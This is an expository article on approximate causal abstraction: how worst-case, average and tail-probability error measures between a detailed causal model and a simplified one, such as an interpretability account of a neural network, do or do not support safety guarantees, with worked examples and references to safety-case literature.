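# Approximate abstraction: when an imperfect high-level model of a system still supports guarantees

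## What approximate abstraction means and what a guarantee requires

An abstraction of a system is a simpler description that people can use in place of the full one. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking molecules, and a political scientist may predict an election from the behaviour of a few large groups of voters. Such descriptions seldom fit perfectly. Real gases depart from the ideal gas law, for example, but the law is still very useful. The two main problems in the theory of approximate abstraction are how to define how close a simple model is to a detailed one, and what people can still conclude about the real system when the two differ slightly.

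Much of the recent interest comes from work on neural networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm that a person can read. Suppose the resulting algorithm never produces a dangerous output. The network never does either if the algorithm fits it perfectly, but if the fit is imperfect, whether the guarantee carries over depends on the kind of imperfection. The many definitions of "close" in the literature lead to quite different answers.

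### Causal models and interventions

Most of this literature describes both the system and its simplification as structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations. The exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and a complete setting of them is called a context. Every other variable is endogenous, which means that an equation gives its value in terms of other variables. If no variable depends on itself through a chain of equations, evaluating the equations in order gives each endogenous variable exactly one value in a given context. In an ordinary feed-forward neural network, for example, the input is the context, the activations are the endogenous variables, and the weights define the equations.

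An intervention sets some variables to chosen values and leaves all the other equations unchanged. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. The room is light if either bulb is on or daylight comes in. Removing the first bulb is an intervention that sets its variable to 0 and leaves the equation for the light in the room unchanged. The room has no curtains, so nobody can intervene on the daylight. Because some interventions are impossible, the paper attaches a list of allowed interventions to each model, and later writers have kept the practice.

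Comparing two models requires a translation between them. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of a vote on a proposition with 99 voters and two campaign advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, each advertisement, and the overall total. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, replaces the individual votes with the totals for three groups of 33 voters, and records only which side won instead of the overall total. The abstraction map τ turns any complete low-level state into a high-level state, in this case by adding up the votes in each group and determining the winner.

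A second map, ω, translates interventions. Airing an advertisement is the same act at both levels, but forcing voter 3 to vote yes matches no intervention on the high-level variables, because the other 32 members of the group can still vote either way, so this does not fix the group's total. Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ by applying τ to every low-level state compatible with an intervention. If the resulting set is exactly the set of states compatible with some high-level intervention, that intervention is the translation. Otherwise the low-level intervention has no translation, and the comparison leaves it out.

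### The square whose two routes must agree

Picture a square. At the bottom left corner are a context and an intervention, both in low-level terms. The bottom edge stands for running the low-level model, which leads to a low-level state at the bottom right, and the right-hand edge stands for applying τ, which leads up to a high-level state at the top right. There is another way to get there. The left-hand edge translates the context and the intervention into high-level terms, and the top edge runs the high-level model on them. The high-level model is an exact abstraction if both routes end at the same state for every context u and every allowed intervention i:

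τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

L(u, i) is the state that the low-level model reaches in context u under intervention i, H is the equivalent function for the high-level model, and τ_U maps low-level contexts to high-level ones. When the equation holds for every context and allowed intervention, we can compute the effects of these interventions on the high-level variables using only the high-level model.

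Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments with different diets gave contradictory results. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the contradiction to a bad abstraction. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and according to the consensus they cite, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart. A low-level model that tracks LDL and HDL separately can predict a different effect for each diet, while a high-level model that includes only total cholesterol must predict the same effect for both. No equation linking total cholesterol to heart disease can fix this, so the high-level model needs both variables.

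Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the formal notion in 2017 under the name "exact transformation". In their version, the context is drawn from a probability distribution, and the two routes must lead to the same distribution over high-level states for every allowed intervention. Beckers and Halpern showed that this condition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose two unrelated models allow only the empty intervention, which changes nothing, and each puts all its probability on a single context. Each model then always ends in one state. If τ sends every state of the first model to the one state that the second model reaches, the second model counts as an exact transformation of the first. The same construction works in the other direction.

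They fixed this by requiring agreement for every possible distribution, which for these models amounts to agreement in every context. They also tied ω to τ by the rule above and required τ to reach every high-level state. The displayed equation belongs to this stricter definition. Interpretability researchers mostly have in mind a special case called constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable summarises its own separate block of low-level variables, as the group totals do. One further block may hold variables that the high-level model drops.

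### Why exactness is too much to ask

Few scientific models pass the exact test. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) give the example of El Niño, the recurrent warming of the equatorial Pacific. Earlier researchers had used wind speeds and sea surface temperatures from a grid of locations to learn a model with two high-level variables, one for the wind and one for the sea. One state of the sea variable matched what climate scientists call El Niño. The model was informative about causes, but its predictions were only approximately right. Beckers and colleagues wanted a theory in which such a model counts as a partial success and the size of its error can be measured.

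Neural networks raise the same problem even though, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, an experimenter can measure and set every activation exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain. The resulting low-level causal account is complete, but no human can follow it. People want a readable algorithm and some assurance that it describes the network and isn't just a plausible description. Exact abstraction is poorly suited to this because, as Geiger and colleagues note, it either holds or fails, so an algorithm that is wrong on one input in a billion fails just as one that is wrong about everything does.

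Relaxing the test is risky, though. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Anyone who accepts an imperfect model therefore has to say how it is imperfect. Calling it "approximate" is not specific enough, because the word can refer to at least three separate things.

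### Discrepancy, aggregation and coverage

One choice is how to measure the discrepancy between the two routes for a single context and intervention. If the high-level state is a temperature, the natural measure is the difference in degrees. If it is a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", the measure can be 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement. If the models produce probability distributions, the measure must be a distance between distributions.

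We must also choose which contexts and interventions to collect these discrepancies over, and how to combine them into one number. Geiger and colleagues keep these choices separate from the measure of a single discrepancy. Their general definition takes a similarity function, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the expected value. They illustrate it with a low-level model that adds two whole numbers and a high-level model that adds only multiples of ten. The map τ rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 14 + 13 the routes agree, because the sum is 27, which rounds down to 20, and 10 + 10 is also 20. For 17 + 15 they disagree, because 32 rounds down to 30 but the high-level model still gives 20. The routes differ by ten exactly when the last digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. So if all pairs are equally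 likely, the same two models and the same measure of a single discrepancy give an average discrepancy of 4.5, a maximum of 10, and no discrepancy in more than half of all cases.

Finally, coverage is the share of the system that the high-level model accounts for. An alignment between a network and an algorithm usually leaves some low-level variables without a high-level counterpart. Geiger and colleagues put these variables in a separate cell and call them "forgotten". Forgetting a variable causes error only if its influence is lost from the remaining equations. Their example is a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. Its output is half the sum of three hidden units, y1, y2 and y3, where y3 equals x1 + x2. Deleting y3 loses nothing if the output is rewritten as half of y1 + y2 + x1 + x2.

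A low average discrepancy on test inputs does not establish coverage. The unmapped part of a network may do nothing on those inputs but a great deal on others, and the measured discrepancy will be the same whether or not the unmapped part matters on other inputs.

### What a guarantee has to contain

A guarantee is a statement that a named property holds over a named domain. To be usable, it must also include an error measure, a bound on the error, the confidence that the bound is correct, and the assumptions used in the derivation. The domain includes the permitted inputs and interventions. If the error measure is an average or a probability, the domain also includes the distribution over them.

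A worst-case error bound guarantees a safety property when it is smaller than the margin, the distance between the high-level model's predictions and the safety limit. Suppose a simplified model of a reactor never predicts a temperature above 80 degrees, and the safe limit is 100. If the model is never wrong by more than 15 degrees, the reactor never exceeds 95. An average error of 15 degrees would not guarantee safety, because individual errors can be larger than the average and the reactor could still exceed 100.

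An accuracy guarantee also has no definite meaning unless it specifies the distribution of inputs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and whose developer has promised 90% accuracy. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs correctly reports 94%, while another who reverses the proportions correctly reports 86%. With cats and dogs in roughly the proportions found in Germany, where the developer plans to sell the system, accuracy is 90.7%.

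Safety engineers bring such claims together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The standard definition, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) quote in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment", so the domain is part of the concept. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, is the most explicit model for the quantitative parts. It considers an AI research agent that works inside a sealed data centre and learns to be honest by debating against another AI system. The argument has to show that the agent gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε of cases, and that this fraction will not grow during use. It also has to show separately that errors at rate ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome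 in that setting, because an error bound alone does not establish that the remaining errors are harmless. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does the worst damage it could. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument along these lines, since several of the steps still lack evidence.

Confidence in a claim is separate from any probability the claim states. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggest claims of the form "the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than Z%", and then ask how confident one should be that such a claim is true. They compare this to a weather forecast, where the forecaster gives a chance of sun and you use the forecaster's record to judge how far to trust it. Confidence also falls quickly as an argument gets longer. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a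 safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. Treating the components as independent, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence in the conclusion (0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95). A claim about a neural network that relies on a high-level model has several such components, including the choice of τ, the error estimate and the match between test conditions and real use.

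Actual safety cases often fall short of this standard. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often appeal to a baseline ("no worse than" some existing system) without setting a numerical threshold or a budget for failures. The budget matters because total harm depends on how much a system is used as well as on its failure rate. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more generally that even rare failures can add up to substantial risk at large scale. At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handles a billion requests a day would have about a thousand failures daily.

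### A system with one bad input

A small invented system shows how the definitions differ. It receives one of 2^20 (1,048,576) equally likely inputs. Its internal detector, T, equals 1 on exactly one input, u*, and 0 on all others. The output Y equals T, and an output of 1 is unsafe.

As a structural causal model, the system has the input as its context and two endogenous variables, T and Y. T is 1 if the input is u* and 0 otherwise, and Y = T. The high-level model has one endogenous variable, Y, with the equation Y = 0. The abstraction map τ keeps the value of Y and discards the value of T. In the basic version, the only allowed intervention is the empty one, meaning the system runs on its input and no variable is set from outside. The two routes around the square then agree on every input except u*. The high-level model satisfies the property "Y is never 1", but the system violates it on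 u*.

This happens because the faulty model omits the detector's influence as well as the detector T itself. A high-level model with the single equation "Y = 1 if the input is u*, otherwise Y = 0" also omits T, but it is an exact abstraction in the basic version because it keeps that influence.

Allowing more interventions can reveal larger errors. Suppose an experimenter forces T to equal 1. Beckers and Halpern's rule translates this into the empty intervention, because fixing T does not restrict the values that Y could take in the high-level model. The low-level route now ends at Y = 1 for every input while the high-level route still ends at 0, so a model that was wrong on one input in a million is wrong on all of them. Geiger and colleagues translate only interventions that act on whole blocks of mapped variables, and T belongs to none. Their definition therefore excludes forcing T from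 the tests and does not reveal this defect, though the model still has it.

The distribution matters just as much. If the unsafe input u* had probability zero, the high-level model would be an exact transformation of the system in the original sense of Rubenstein and colleagues, but anyone could still type u* in.

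## Worst-case error between two causal models

One way to turn many discrepancies into a single number is to keep only the largest. Beckers and colleagues based their 2019 theory of approximate abstraction on this choice. A guarantee follows from a bound on the largest discrepancy in two lines of algebra, but a single bad case can make the bound useless.

### Measuring the largest gap

The theory starts from a metric, a function d that gives the distance between any two states of a model. Distances are symmetric, two different states are always a positive distance apart, and a detour through a third state never shortens the trip. Beckers and colleagues first compare models that share their variables and allowed interventions and differ only in their equations. The distance between two such models is

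d_max(M₁, M₂) = max over u and i of d(M₁(u, i), M₂(u, i))

where u ranges over all contexts and i over all allowed interventions. If this number is at most α, then M₁ is an α-approximation of M₂, and the two models' predictions never differ by more than α. The definition assumes finitely many variables and values, so a largest gap always exists.

A high-level model H has different variables from the low-level model L, so the comparison has to go through the abstraction map τ:

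d_τ(L, H) = min over τ_U of [ max over u and i of d(τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i))) ]

Here d measures distance between high-level states. The minimum is over all maps τ_U from low-level contexts to high-level ones that cover every high-level context. H is a τ-α approximate abstraction of L if d_τ(L, H) is at most α. When α = 0, this is exact abstraction. If τ leaves every state unchanged, the condition reduces to the one for d_max.

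In the El Niño example, W and T are the low-level maps of wind speed and sea surface temperature, and C and E are the high-level wind and temperature variables. T depends on W and on unmeasured causes U, which may also affect the wind. An intervention sets the whole wind map to some pattern w. This can't be carried out in practice, but the equations still determine its effect. Applying the low-level equation to w and summarising the resulting temperature map gives a value e. Translating w into a value of C and applying the high-level equation gives e′. The error is the largest distance between e and e′ over all wind patterns and contexts, under the best choice of τ_U.

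As in the cholesterol example, many wind patterns with different effects share one value of C, and in a given context the high-level model makes a single prediction for all of them. If one pattern leads to 1 degree of warming and another to 3 degrees, any single prediction is wrong by at least 1 degree for one of them, so α is at least 1 whatever equation the modeller writes.

### From a small error to a safety claim

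Suppose each high-level state s has a danger score g(s), and the system is safe as long as the score never exceeds a limit c. To use an error bound, we need nearby states to have similar scores. The usual way to express this is a Lipschitz condition, which requires a constant λ such that

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ λ · d(s, s′) for all states s and s′.

Now suppose the high-level model's score never exceeds c − m, in any context and under any allowed intervention, so that m is the margin. Suppose also that d_τ(L, H) is at most α, and take a map τ_U that achieves the minimum. For any context u and allowed intervention i, let s = τ(L(u, i)) be the real outcome and s′ = H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) the predicted one. Then

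g(s) ≤ g(s′) + λ · d(s, s′) ≤ (c − m) + λα.

If λα is at most m, the right-hand side is at most c, so the real system stays within the limit in every context and under every allowed intervention.

For example, let E be the average sea temperature around a reef, and let the score measure heat stress on the coral, rising by 2 points per degree. The limit is 10, and the high-level model never predicts a score above 7, which leaves a margin of 3. If the temperature error is at most 1.2 degrees, the real score can reach at most 7 + 2.4 = 9.4, which is below the limit. If the error can be 2 degrees, the bound rises to 11, which is above the limit. The reef may still be safe, but the bound no longer guarantees it, because the largest error might occur in the hottest context, with the real temperature higher than predicted.

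The safety guarantee depends only on the product λα. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies α by 1.8 and divides λ by 1.8, so a reader can't judge safety from an α quoted without its metric and danger score.

The same reasoning can justify choosing one action over another. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it does not know. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (2025) relies on a lemma that limits how much an action's expected reward can change under abstraction to the sum of two of the abstraction's error terms. Suppose the sum is 0.1 and the abstract model gives two actions expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. The first action's real expected reward is then at least 0.7 and the second's is at most 0.6, so the first is better. If the abstract rewards were 0.8 and 0.65, the possible ranges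 would overlap and the second action could be better.

Minimizing over τ_U limits the guarantee to claims about all contexts together, and it can fail for claims about particular inputs. Beckers and colleagues allow the best choice of τ_U because they think the translation of contexts plays no major role, which is right for the first kind of claim. The detector system from the previous section outputs 1 only on the dangerous input u*. Suppose a high-level model predicts 1 only on some other input v. If τ_U swaps u* and v, the two routes agree everywhere, so the model counts as an exact abstraction even though it predicts 1 for the wrong input. Claiming that a particular input is safe therefore requires fixing τ_U in advance.

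### How errors combine

Modellers often simplify in stages. In Beckers and colleagues' account of the ideal gas law, treating collisions between molecules as frictionless is an approximation, and replacing the molecules' kinetic energies with a temperature is an abstraction. The order of the two steps affects the total error.

If a model is abstracted exactly and the result is then approximated, the approximation error carries over unchanged. Suppose H is an exact abstraction of L, and H′ is an α-approximation of H. For any context u and intervention i, τ(L(u, i)) equals H's prediction because the abstraction is exact, and H′ predicts a state within α of H's prediction. So H′ is a τ-α approximate abstraction of L.

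In the other order, we replace the real system L′ with a simplified low-level model L that is always within α of it, and H is an exact abstraction of L. The difficulty is that α now measures distance between low-level states, while a claim about H needs distance between high-level states. The total error is at most kα, where k is the largest value of

(high-level distance between τ(s′) and τ(s)) ÷ (low-level distance between s′ and s)

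over the pairs of different states that L′ and L reach in the same context under the same intervention. The proof is short. The two low-level states are at most α apart, τ stretches that distance by a factor of at most k, and H predicts exactly τ(s).

The size of k depends heavily on τ. Suppose there are 33 temperature sensors, the low-level distance is the largest difference at any one sensor, and α is 0.1 degrees. If τ averages the readings, k is at most 1 and the high-level error is at most 0.1. If τ adds them up, k can be 33 and the error 3.3. If τ records only whether the first sensor is above 28 degrees, as 0 or 1, readings of 27.95 and 28.05 get different labels. The ratio for that pair is 10, and the error is 1, the largest possible. Labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" are set by thresholds of this kind. It is usually better to keep the high-level variable continuous and account for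 the limit in the danger score and the margin.

The two results extend to a chain of approximate abstractions. If a middle model is within α of the system and the top model is within β of the middle one, the triangle inequality gives a total error of at most β + kα, where k is the stretch of the second map. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that any good error measure should have a bound of this sort. Modellers often check a new model only against its predecessor, and without such a bound a series of small steps could end far from the starting point. They want errors simply to add, which for metric-based measures requires maps that never stretch distances, so that k is at most 1. (Their own measure uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence and meets the requirement without any condition on the maps.)

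Rischel and Weichwald also add the error between the low-level model and reality. A low-level climate model only approximates the Pacific, so its error has to be added to the total for any claim about the ocean. For a neural network this term is zero, because the low-level equations define the network exactly.

### Constructive abstraction

In constructive abstraction, introduced in the previous section, each high-level variable summarises its own block of low-level variables, and τ splits into one function per high-level variable. The allowed interventions must also include every low-level intervention that ω can translate, even those on dropped variables, so modellers cannot improve the apparent fit by leaving some out.

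This has become the standard setting. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses it throughout its comparison of more than thirty measures of explanation quality. Even in this setting, not every approximate abstraction splits into an exact abstraction followed by an approximation. Beckers and colleagues give a counterexample with three binary variables.

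The first lamp copies the context U, the second copies the first, and the third copies the second. The high-level model merges the first and third lamps into one variable, Y₁, whose value is a pair, and keeps the second lamp as Y₂. Its equations are Y₁ = (U, U) and Y₂ = the first component of Y₁. An experimenter may set the first and third lamps only together. The distance between two states is the number of lamps on which they differ.

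The two routes agree when there is no intervention. They also agree when the experimenter sets the outer lamps, because the middle lamp copies the first in both models. But if the experimenter sets the middle lamp to a value other than U, the real third lamp follows it, while the high-level model leaves both outer lamps at U. The routes then differ on one lamp, so the error is 1.

Better high-level equations cannot remove this error. Setting the outer pair changes the middle lamp, so Y₂ must depend on Y₁. Setting the middle lamp changes the third, so Y₁ must also depend on Y₂. A model without causal loops cannot contain both dependencies, so there is no exact high-level model for H to approximate.

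The opposite order works. If we rewire the third lamp to copy U directly, H is an exact abstraction of the altered system, which never differs from the real one by more than one lamp. Beckers and colleagues prove that, for every constructive map, some model with the same low-level variables but different equations has H as an exact abstraction. An algorithm can find such a model in time polynomial in the number of interventions multiplied by the number of contexts.

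Without a constructive map, even this can fail. In another of their examples, the low-level variables A, B and C each copy a context whose only value is 0, and τ records whether A differs from B and whether B differs from C. The high-level model always predicts no differences. For that prediction to be exact, A would have to follow B whenever an experimenter sets B, and B would have to follow A whenever an experimenter sets A, which again creates a loop.

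The proof of the theorem about constructive maps never uses the size of α, so the theorem applies to very inaccurate high-level models as well as good ones. It also puts no limit on how far the altered system is from the real one. For the detector system, the construction produces a system whose output is always 0. The high-level model describes this altered system perfectly because the construction has removed the defect.

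Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, give the current general form of the theory. They treat an abstraction as a consistent matching between the questions we can answer with each model, such as "what happens to the output if we set these variables?", and prove that composing exact abstractions gives another exact abstraction. They also define a stronger kind, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each high-level equation corresponds to its own piece of the low-level model.

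For deterministic models such as neural networks, a constructive abstraction is mechanism-level exactly when its blocks pass a test on the low-level causal graph, which doesn't require running any interventions. For each high-level variable X, no low-level variable in another high-level variable's block may influence X's block by a path that avoids the blocks of X's parents. The blocks in the lamp example fail because the middle lamp feeds the third directly, while the high-level model has no arrow from Y₂ to Y₁.

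This suggests a way to check a proposed explanation with less work, one equation at a time instead of one combination of interventions at a time. For approximate fits, though, the error in each equation would carry into the later ones, and each could amplify it. Lorenz and Tull's theorems cover exact agreement, and the two refer readers to Rischel and Weichwald for how error bounds behave. They also leave open whether every constructive abstraction of practical interest is mechanism-level.

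### What the number depends on

Whether a model looks good can depend on the choice of metric. Beckers and colleagues imagine five variables, including gender and height, and a distance that gives each variable a weight. Researchers can give weight 0 to a variable they don't care about. (Strictly, a zero weight breaks the rule that different states are a positive distance apart.) For a safety claim, the metric has to give weight to the variables that affect danger. If the danger score depends on height and the metric ignores it, two states at distance 0 can have different scores, so no Lipschitz constant exists and even α = 0 guarantees nothing about the score.

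A metric can also be too strict. If any two different states are at distance 1, the worst-case error is 1 whenever the models disagree anywhere. This brings back the all-or-nothing test that approximate abstraction was supposed to replace. With an error of 1, the margin argument works only in the trivial case where no high-level state is dangerous.

Rischel and Weichwald object to relying on a metric at all. Choosing one means deciding how important the high-level variables are before knowing whether they are any good. It also requires knowing what the model is for, and someone who knows that could test the model on the task directly. The objection is strong for a general-purpose scientific model but weaker for a safety claim, because anyone making one has to define a danger score anyway. We can measure the distance between two states by the difference in their danger scores, which sets λ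 to 1 and makes α a direct bound on the error in the score.

The worst-case error depends just as much on which interventions we allow. Beckers and Halpern describe an object with a velocity, a height and a mass, and a high-level model that keeps only its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone does not restrict the energies, since velocity and height can still vary, so their rule translates it into the empty intervention. But raising the mass of an object 1 metre above the ground from 1 to 10 kilograms raises its potential energy from 9.81 to 98.1 joules, while the high-level model makes the same prediction before and after. Its worst-case error is therefore at least 44 joules, half the difference between the two values, however we translate the context. If we allow only the empty intervention and interventions that set all three variables at once, the error is zero.

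The worst-case error α is a maximum over a list of interventions. Removing interventions from the list cannot raise α, so a small α may only mean that the list is short. Interpretability researchers often use one such list, the interchange interventions. Lorenz and Tull show that agreement under interchange interventions amounts to constructive abstraction restricted to internal states that real inputs produce. This agreement doesn't cover an attacker who can write directly to a network's activations, because the attacker can set states that no real input produces.

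### The cost of covering every case

Computing the worst-case error directly means checking every context with every allowed intervention. In a model with 50 binary internal variables, an experimenter can leave each one alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which gives 3⁵⁰ interventions, or about 7 × 10²³. Testing a sample can't provide a guarantee, because the largest error in the sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum. A guarantee requires a method that bounds many cases at once, as some neural network verifiers do. The minimum over τ_U is easier to handle, because any particular τ_U gives a valid upper bound, even if it isn't the best one.

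Rare cases can also dominate a worst-case error. A heater could bring a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Someone who sets the room to 70°F does not expect this, but a worst-case error includes it because it is one low-level way to carry out the intervention. Beckers and colleagues note that abstraction often aims to exclude such cases, as when physicists apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium. They add probabilities, which replaces part of the maximum with an average. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) instead measures the error over a chosen subset of environments.

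Excluding a case is reasonable if something prevents it from happening, as when a fan circulates the air and keeps the corner from superheating. For software that strangers can use, rarity under normal conditions is a poor reason to exclude an input, because an attacker can search for that input.

The detector system is such a case. With the ordinary difference between outputs as the metric, its one unsafe input makes α equal to 1, the largest value possible. The danger score is the output itself, so λ is also 1. An output of 1 is unsafe, so the limit c and the margin must both be below 1, and the argument correctly gives no guarantee. But a high-level model that was wrong on every input would also have an α of 1, so an engineer cannot use α to judge how close the model is to being right. If a filter blocked u*, the error over the remaining inputs would fall to 0 and the guarantee would hold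 for all of them, but the engineer would have to find u* before building that filter.

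## Average error and the probability of a large error

Unlike the worst-case error, the average error distinguishes a high-level model that is wrong only on the detector's one bad input from a model that is wrong on every input. If all 2^20 inputs are equally likely, the mean error is 1/2^20 (about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷) for the first model and 1 for the second. But calculating an average requires a probability distribution, so the reliability of any guarantee based on it depends on how closely that distribution matches the inputs the system actually receives.

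### Expected distance and tail probability

Beckers and colleagues add a probability Pr to the contexts of each causal model. They then define the distance between a low-level model L and a high-level model H as

d_τ(L, H) = min over τ_U of [ max over i of Σ_u Pr(u) · d(τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i))) ]

The average-error definition replaces the worst-case definition's maximum over contexts with an average, but keeps the maximum over interventions. The probability of each high-level context must now equal the total probability of the low-level contexts that τ_U maps to it. In the El Niño example, the result is the temperature error averaged over the unmeasured causes, for the wind pattern that makes this average largest.

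Suppose a model allows 1,000 interventions, and H is wrong by 1 in every context under one of them and exactly right under the rest. The definition gives an error of 1 because it takes the maximum over interventions. Averaging over interventions as well as contexts would give 0.001.

Someone who worries only about serious mistakes can use the tail probability instead:

d_β(L, H) = min over τ_U of [ max over i of Pr(the distance between the two routes is at least β) ]

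If β is 2 degrees and this number is 0.01, then under any allowed intervention the model is off by 2 degrees or more in at most 1% of contexts. The two measures can rank models differently. One model might always be off by half a degree, while another is exact in 99% of contexts and off by 10 degrees in the rest. The first has the larger mean error, 0.5 degrees compared with 0.1, but it is never off by 2 degrees or more, while the second is in 1% of contexts. The first model is therefore better for a safety claim with a margin of 2 degrees.

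In this probabilistic setting, exact abstraction means that both routes give the same distribution over high-level states under every allowed intervention. An expected distance of 0 implies exact abstraction, but the converse can fail, although Beckers and colleagues state that the two are equivalent. Suppose a fair coin and a switch control a lamp. The lamp is lit on heads when the switch is off, and on tails when the switch is on. A high-level model ignores the switch and always lights the lamp on heads. The lamp is lit half the time in both models at both settings, so the distributions match. But with the switch on, the models give different results on every toss. Swapping heads and tails through τ_U only moves the disagreement to the other setting, so the expected distance is 1. Matching distributions are therefore enough to support a claim about how often the lamp is lit, but not about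 whether it is lit on a particular toss.

### How an intervention is carried out

A high-level intervention such as "set the room to 70°F" can be carried out in many low-level ways, including superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Beckers and colleagues weight these ways with an intervention distribution, Pr(i | j), which is the probability that someone who performs the high-level intervention j does so through the low-level intervention i. The error for j is averaged over contexts and over these low-level interventions, and the overall error is the largest such average over all j.

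Suppose a model predicts the temperature at a desk from the room's average temperature. It is off by half a degree when the heater's fan works, and by 60 degrees when the heater superheats a corner, which happens one time in 1,000. The average error is about 0.56 degrees, compared with 60 under the worst low-level intervention. The definition requires every low-level version of j to have a positive probability, so a modeller can assign a bad case a low probability but can't leave it out.

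The result then depends on the modeller's estimate of those probabilities. In the detector system, Beckers and Halpern's rule translates forcing T to 1, forcing T to 0 and leaving T alone all into the empty high-level intervention. If an experimenter forces T to 1 with probability q, the expected error is at least q, since the model is always wrong in that case. Unless q is tiny, the expected error mostly reflects the modeller's guess about how often someone will force T to 1.

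The average error can also depend on the order of sampling. Méloux and colleagues define two versions of their causal abstraction error. The top-down version samples a high-level intervention and then a low-level one compatible with it, while the bottom-up version samples a low-level intervention and translates it upwards. For example, one high-level intervention might have 999 low-level versions, on which the model has no error, and another might have a single version, on which the model is wrong by 1. If every choice is uniform, the bottom-up error is 0.001 and the top-down error is 0.5.

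### Three choices in one definition

Geiger and colleagues give a general form that covers most of these measures:

error = S over I ~ P of Sim(τ(L under I), H under ω(I))

Sim compares two high-level states, P is a probability distribution over interventions, and S is a statistic that summarizes the resulting distribution of Sim values as one number. Geiger and colleagues treat giving a network an input as an intervention, so P covers inputs as well as changes to internal variables. If S is the expected value, the result is an average error. If S is the maximum, the result is the worst-case error over the interventions that P covers, and if S is the probability that Sim reaches β, it is a tail probability. Readers need to check whether a higher or lower number is better. The definition accepts a model when the number is above a cutoff, which suits a similarity score, but in the paper's addition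 example Sim is a difference, so lower is better.

The first section's figures for that example, a mean error of 4.5 and a maximum of 10, assume that all pairs of last digits are equally likely. A last digit d produces a carry with d of the ten possible digits (3 does so with 7, 8 and 9). So 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 of the 100 pairs carry, and the probability of any error is 0.45. In a shop where every price ends in 9, every sum of two prices carries and the mean error is 10. If no last digit is above 4, no sum carries and the mean error is 0.

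The most widely used measure in interpretability is another instance, and it relies on interchange interventions. An interchange intervention runs a model on a base input but sets some internal variables to the values they take on a second input, called the source. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task about two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A readable algorithm computes whether the left pair matches (Y₁), whether the right pair matches (Y₂), and whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal. If the base input has two pentagons on the left and a triangle and a square on the right, Y₁ is true, Y₂ is false, and the answer is "false". If the source input has two triangles on the right, copying its value of Y₂ into the base run changes the algorithm's answer to "true". The experimenter copies the network activations aligned with Y₂ in the same way and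 checks whether the network's answer changes too.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the probability that the network and the algorithm give the same output under an interchange intervention drawn from a chosen distribution. In the general form, Sim is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they don't, and S is the expected value. An accuracy of 95% is therefore an average error of 0.05. If every source input is the same as its base input, the interventions change nothing inside the network, and the accuracy is how often the algorithm predicts the network's ordinary output.

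This accuracy doesn't measure the size of an error. Beckers and colleagues raised the same objection to an earlier measure, the structural intervention distance, which counts the pairs of variables for which two models disagree about one variable's effect on the other. They wanted to know how far apart the models' predictions were.

The accuracy also doesn't show where the failures are, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out. Suppose one input in 40 is faulty, and an interchange intervention fails whenever it uses a faulty input as base or source. If an experimenter picks both inputs at random, the accuracy is (39/40)², or about 95%. Failures scattered evenly over all inputs could produce the same figure, but here the high-level model passes every test that takes both inputs from the other 97.5%. The paper's method looks for such subsets. An engineer who could recognise and block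 the faulty inputs would have a much stronger claim about the rest.

### From a small average to a safety claim

Markov's inequality turns a bound on the average into a bound on the tail. Fix an intervention, and let D be the distance between the two routes in a random context, with a mean of at most α. D is at least β in the contexts where it reaches β, and at least 0 in all others. Its mean is therefore at least β · Pr(D ≥ β), which gives

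Pr(D ≥ β) ≤ α / β

The danger score from the previous section changes by at most λ per unit of distance. If the high-level model always stays at least m below the limit, the real system can exceed the limit only when D is greater than m/λ, so the probability of exceeding it is at most λα/m. In the reef example, the margin is 3 points and each degree adds 2 points, so the real heat stress can exceed the limit only when the temperature error is above 1.5 degrees. If the mean error is 0.1 degrees, the heat stress exceeds the limit in at most 0.1/1.5 of contexts, or about 6.7%. If the error were never more than 1.2 degrees, the heat stress would not exceed the limit in any context.

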